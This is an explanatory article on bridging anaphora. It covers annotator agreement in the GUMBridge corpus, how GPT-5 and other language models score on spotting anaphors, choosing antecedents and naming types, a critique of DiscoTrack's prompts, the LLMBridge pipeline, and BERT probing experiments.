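Annotators then chose one or more of 11 types. The table shows an example of each type, with the antecedent before the anaphor, and how often annotators chose it.

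| Group | Type | Example | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Relative | several women ... other women | 1,200 |
| Comparison | Sense | the Chinese restaurant ... the Italian one | 521 |
| Comparison | Time | Wednesday, March 3rd ... the following Wednesday | 436 |
| Entity | Associative | a murder ... the victim | 2,880 |
| Entity | Part and whole | a large house ... the door | 460 |
| Entity | Property | a bouquet of roses ... the scent | 148 |
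| Entity | Result | my flour ... the bread | 102 |
| Set | Member | several books ... the mystery novel | 391 |
| Set | Subset | a group of students ... the boys | 178 |
| Set | Part of a span | Sunday ... the morning | 169 |
| Other | Other | Sensational Cakes (a shop) ... the cakes | 67 |

About 14% of cases have more than one label. "The following Wednesday", for instance, is both a time comparison and a relative comparison. Half of all cases are associative, including the school and its nurse. Levine and Zeldes acknowledge that this type is very broad and say they grouped some varieties because annotators couldn't reliably tell them apart.

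### Why people disagree about what to mark

To measure agreement, Levine and Zeldes had four pairs of annotators each label eight documents. They were pair B, and the other annotators were linguistics graduate students with several hours of training.

| Pair | Spotting cases (F1) | Choosing the antecedent (accuracy) | Naming the type (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 94% | 0.86 |
| B | 0.79 | 90% | 0.80 |
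| C | 0.47 | 70% | 0.58 |
| D | 0.24 | 45% | 0.58 |
| All | 0.62 | 84% | 0.76 |

The antecedent scores cover only the 336 cases that both annotators spotted, and the type scores cover only the 283 of those for which they also chose the same antecedent. This probably excludes the hardest cases, so agreement on antecedents and types would be lower if annotators had to judge every case.

Pairs A, C and D had the same training, yet their F1 for spotting ranged from 0.24 to 0.83. Each pair had different documents, which could explain part of the range. Even the two people who wrote the rules differed. The second marked 93% of the phrases that the first marked, but the first marked only 68% of the phrases that the second marked, so the second marked over a third more phrases.

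Spotting is harder to agree on than the other two steps, partly because annotators have to check every new noun phrase in a document. When they choose an antecedent or a type, the phrase has already been picked out. Spotting is also difficult because a bridging phrase such as "the nurse" has the same form as "the moon", which isn't one.

An earlier trial by the same researchers shows that some of the disagreement is oversight. In *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora* (2025), Levine and Zeldes report that two annotators per document reached an F1 of only 0.38. The researchers then reviewed 172 cases that only the second annotator had marked, and decided that 64 (37%) could reasonably count as bridging. The first annotator had evidently overlooked these or judged them too strictly. Both the guidelines and the scores improved between this trial and the study with four pairs.

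The rest of the disagreement often depends on what the annotator knows. One annotator linked "Leucippus and Democritus" to an earlier mention of "ancient Greek philosophers" but didn't link "Aristotle", presumably because Aristotle needed no introduction. The rule depends on whether a reader needs the antecedent, which varies with what the reader knows. Levine and Zeldes recommend using a reference source such as Wikipedia to decide what counts as general knowledge. By that standard, all three philosophers would probably count as known, so none would be a bridging case.

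An annotator's knowledge affects the later steps too. In a text about growing cacti, "the first pad" links back to "the cuttings". An annotator who doesn't know that each cutting is a whole pad could easily label the pad as part of a cutting. Elsewhere, a narrator thinks about looking over "the edge", which can validly be read as the edge of a bridge or of the upper levels of a building.

Annotators on other projects also had trouble identifying bridging cases. In GNOME, whose rules ARRAU later extended, annotators agreed on 95.2% of relation labels but unanimously identified only 22% of the cases.

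This limits what a model's score can show, because a phrase that the model marks and the gold annotation leaves out may be a real case that the annotators missed. In the trial, more than a third of the second annotator's extra cases were real.

### GPT-5 on the same three steps

Levine and Zeldes gave GPT-5 and two open models the same three tasks on GUMBridge's test set, which has 562 cases in 32 documents. Each prompt explained all 11 types and included two worked examples. The human figures come from the four pairs, who worked on different documents.

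| | Spotting cases (F1) | Choosing the antecedent (accuracy) | Naming the type (accuracy) | Naming the type (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 84% | 79% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 49% | 69% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 28% | 61% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 17% | 53% | 0.34 |

GPT-5 did better than pair D on every step, but it beat pair C only at naming types. Its antecedent score isn't directly comparable with the 84% for people, because GPT-5 had to find an antecedent for every case in the gold annotation, including those a second annotator might have missed. In a fair comparison, the gap would probably be smaller than 35 points.

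The open models' type scores are weak after correcting for chance. Llama named the type correctly in 61% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.27. Half of all cases are associative, so a model that overuses that label can often be right without distinguishing the types well.

The prompts also contained little text. To identify bridging cases, the models received one sentence at a time with 50 tokens on either side. To find an antecedent, they received the anaphor's sentence and the 150 tokens before it, roughly a paragraph. If a story introduced a school on page one and its nurse on page three, the school would be missing from the prompt. Such cases are uncommon in GUMBridge, so the limit can explain only a small part of GPT-5's errors in choosing antecedents. But a high score would show only that a model can bridge within a paragraph or so. The 50-token limit may have hurt performance more,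 since some antecedents were missing from the prompt when the model had to decide whether a phrase needed one.

GPT-5 did worse on spoken genres than on written ones at all three steps. Levine and Zeldes don't explain the gap. It can't come only from trouble spotting cases, because the model received the cases already marked when it identified antecedents and types.

### DiscoTrack's three bridging tasks

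DiscoTrack covers the same three steps. Bu and colleagues took its items from GUMBridge's test set, but they cite the paper on the earlier trial of 26 documents, so the texts may not match the 32 documents in the test above. In the table, "broad type" means the group, such as comparison or set.

| | Detection (466 items) | Antecedent (195 items) | Exact type (219 items) | Broad type (219 items) |
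|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 57.3 | 19.0 | 32.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, few-shot | 49.1 | 42.1 | 30.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 53.7 | 38.5 | 21.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5, few-shot | 54.3 | 39.0 | 31.5 | 58.9 |

Bu and colleagues describe the detection task as deciding whether a given noun phrase is a bridging anaphor, but their printed prompt asks whether a text contains one, without marking any phrase. The two questions can have opposite answers. In Kim and Mary's story, "Jamie" isn't a bridging anaphor but "the nurse" is, so the answer is no to the described question about "Jamie" and yes to the printed question.

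If the models received the printed prompt with items built for the described task, a model that understood bridging perfectly could score about 50%. Most texts of more than a few sentences contain a case of bridging, so the model would nearly always be right to say yes, but the expected answers seem to be split almost evenly. Two weak models each scored 50.2% (234 of 466), as they would by always giving the same answer. GPT-5's 54.3% is within the margin of error of guessing.

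Bu and her co-authors may have marked the phrase in the actual prompts without printing it that way, or they may have used texts short enough for the printed question to make sense. In either case, GPT-5's score would be real evidence of weakness. But they also report that GPT-5 got almost half the human score on the sample of 30 items, which adds to the doubt. No person had a perfect score on any task, so half the human score would be below 50%, worse than tossing a coin. With so few items this could be bad luck, but it could also happen if the model and the people were answering different questions.

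**Naming the type.** GPT-5 scored 58.9% on the broad type, 12 points above the 47.0% it would get by always choosing the most common group. On the exact type it scored 31.5%, less than half of the 69% it reached in Levine and Zeldes's own test. Since the same model took both tests, much of the difference must come from the set-up. DiscoTrack's prompt gives short definitions with hardly any examples, and one of its labels is misleading. It uses "comparison-ellipsis" for phrases with markers such as "another" or "more", but ellipsis means leaving words out, which describes a different type, the one that covers "the Italian one". A model that relied on the names could easily confuse the two.

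**Finding the antecedent.** With worked examples, GPT-4o mini got 82 of 195 antecedents right (42%) and GPT-5 got 76 (39%), a difference that could be chance. Without examples, GPT-4o mini scored 19.0%. The answer has to be a phrase from the text, so the examples may have helped mostly by showing the model what form of answer to give. GPT-5 scored ten percentage points higher in Levine and Zeldes's own test, which had a fuller prompt and may have used different texts, so the 39% here may understate how well it can find antecedents.

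### LLMBridge: from plain text to linked pairs

In the tests above, somebody had already marked the anaphor before the model looked for its antecedent. A system that reads ordinary text has to do both. In May 2026, Levine and Zeldes released LLMBridge, a pipeline that combines a language model with simple rules. For the last sentence of Kim and Mary's story, it would work like this:

1. Stanza, the automatic coreference system, finds the mentions in the text and groups those that refer to the same entity.
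2. The language model reads the sentence with up to 150 tokens of earlier text and lists any bridging anaphors. Suppose it lists only "the nurse".
3. A rule picks out phrases that often involve bridging, such as those with "another" or "different" and two-word phrases beginning with "the". Here it picks "the school" and "the nurse". The model judges these candidates in a second request, and the program combines the two lists.
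4. The program matches each answer to a mention that Stanza found and discards answers that match none. It also discards any entity that the text has mentioned before.
5. For each remaining anaphor, the model reads the sentence and the 150 tokens before it, then names the antecedent or replies that there is none. For "the nurse", it should name "the school".
6. On GUMBridge, the model also names the type of link, here associative.

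The table gives the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, averaged over two runs. A linked pair counts only if both the anaphor and its antecedent are right. Any mention of the right entity except a pronoun is acceptable as the antecedent.

| Corpus | Precision, spotting | Recall, spotting | F1, spotting | F1, linked pairs | Best earlier F1, spotting | Best earlier F1, linked pairs |
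|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUMBridge | 43.3 | 60.6 | 50.4 | 30.7 | – | – |
| ISNotes | 37.3 | 57.2 | 45.1 | 28.7 | 39.9 | 26.2 |
| BASHI | 22.7 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 20.2 | 32.1 | 18.3 |

LLMBridge has the best published scores on all three corpora, but on linked pairs it leads a much smaller trained system from 2023 by only about two points, hardly more than the variation between its own two runs. Its lead is much clearer when it is given the anaphors and only has to find their antecedents. On that task it scored 58.4% on ISNotes and 56.4% on BASHI, against previous best scores of 50.1% and 38.7%. Levine and Zeldes couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant because the older systems' code was incomplete or didn't reproduce the published results.

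The low precision on BASHI probably reflects the corpus more than the model. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it marked roughly 26 phrases per 1,000 tokens on BASHI, 35 on ISNotes and 26 on GUMBridge, while the annotators marked about 8, 23 and 19 respectively. The model's rate was much more consistent across corpora than the annotators' rate, and BASHI's annotators marked so few phrases that even a perfect reader following GUMBridge's rules would get low precision there. The phrases counted as Gemini's errors were also about as far from their supposed antecedents as the ones it marked correctly, as one would expect if some of them were real cases.

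It is less clear how much the pipeline itself contributes. Levine and Zeldes, in *Cracks in the Bridge—or A Bridge Too Far?*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with the simpler GUMBridge prompts and got an F1 of 28.2 for linked pairs, only slightly below LLMBridge's 30.7. GPT-5 scored 21.7 with the simpler prompts, so the choice of model made more difference than the extra steps.

The rules matter more for a small model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.5 for linked pairs on GUMBridge with the full pipeline. Fine-tuning it on about 4,000 labelled cases raised this to 14.2, while Llama 3.3, which is ten times its size, scored 12.2. Without the rules, the fine-tuned model scored only 8.2.

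### Which links models miss

*Cracks in the Bridge* compares the errors of people and models. Against the final labels, people averaged an F1 of 57.9 for linked pairs. On average, 67.9% of the pairs they marked were correct (precision), but they found only 50.6% of the labeled pairs (recall). GPT-5 and Gemini each had precision and recall of about 25%.

People's misses also overlapped less than the models' did. When one person missed a case, the other had found it about half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly missed the same cases, so adding a second model brings in fewer new cases than adding a second person.

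The next table counts labels on cases annotators got right and cases they missed. The totals imply that a case counts as right only if both people, or both models, got it right.

| Type | People: right | People: missed | Models: right | Models: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part and whole | 29 | 24 | 32 | 30 |
| Comparison, relative | 53 | 70 | 35 | 104 |
| Associative | 118 | 305 | 25 | 198 |
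| Comparison, time | 17 | 28 | 1 | 49 |

The models were about as reliable as people at linking parts to wholes. A door and a house go together in almost any text, so the two words are nearly enough to reveal the link. Associative links, such as the one between a business and "the customer", are harder for both people and models, and the models fell much further behind people on them. No word like "another" signals such a link, and it may depend on what the rest of the text is about.

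The models' failure on time comparisons, such as "the following month", needs a different explanation. DiscoTrack uses this phrase as its example of bridging. A model that can calculate when a war ended surely understands that the month after February is March. GPT-5 and Gemini probably worked out the dates but didn't classify the phrases as bridging, or didn't choose the annotators' antecedent. A question such as "In which month did Norton summon the army?" would test whether a model understands the phrase without requiring it to label the phrase as bridging.

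LLMBridge was also more likely to miss a case when the antecedent was further away, even though Levine and Zeldes looked only at antecedents within 150 tokens. This is the best sign in these results that the system has difficulty tracking a text, because the rules about what to mark don't change with distance.

### How far word association goes

Some bridging can be solved by knowing which words go together. *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models* (Pandit and Hou, 2021) measured how much, using BERT and RoBERTa, early language models that fill in blanks. Pandit and Hou inserted "of" and a blank after each anaphor in ISNotes, so "the nurse came" would become "the nurse of ___ came". The earlier mention that the model rated most likely to fill the blank counted as its answer.

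The best model found the right antecedent for 28% of the anaphors without training on the task, compared with 50% for the best trained system of the time. The method suited links such as a principal and a school. It failed on links between a set and its members, because people don't write phrases like "one man of employees", and on links that needed more specific knowledge, such as a consultant and a company called Delmed.

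Pandit and Hou also varied how much text one of the BERT models could see:

| What the model saw | Right antecedents |
|---|---|
| The anaphor alone | 17.2% |
| The sentence with the anaphor | 22.8% |
| The sentences with the anaphor and the antecedent | 27.8% |
| The same sentences with the other words shuffled | 10.9% |

The model chose from an average of 148 earlier mentions, so guessing would have scored below 1%. Given only the anaphor and the list of candidates, it scored 17.2%, well over half of its best score. The text added the remaining ten points, and shuffling its words lowered the score more than removing them.

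Neither GUMBridge nor LLMBridge includes a control like this. Current models know far more than BERT did about which things go together, so they might now find a large share of the antecedents by association alone. Giving Gemini each anaphor with a list of the earlier mentions, but without the text, would show how much of its 57% on GUMBridge depends on reading the text.
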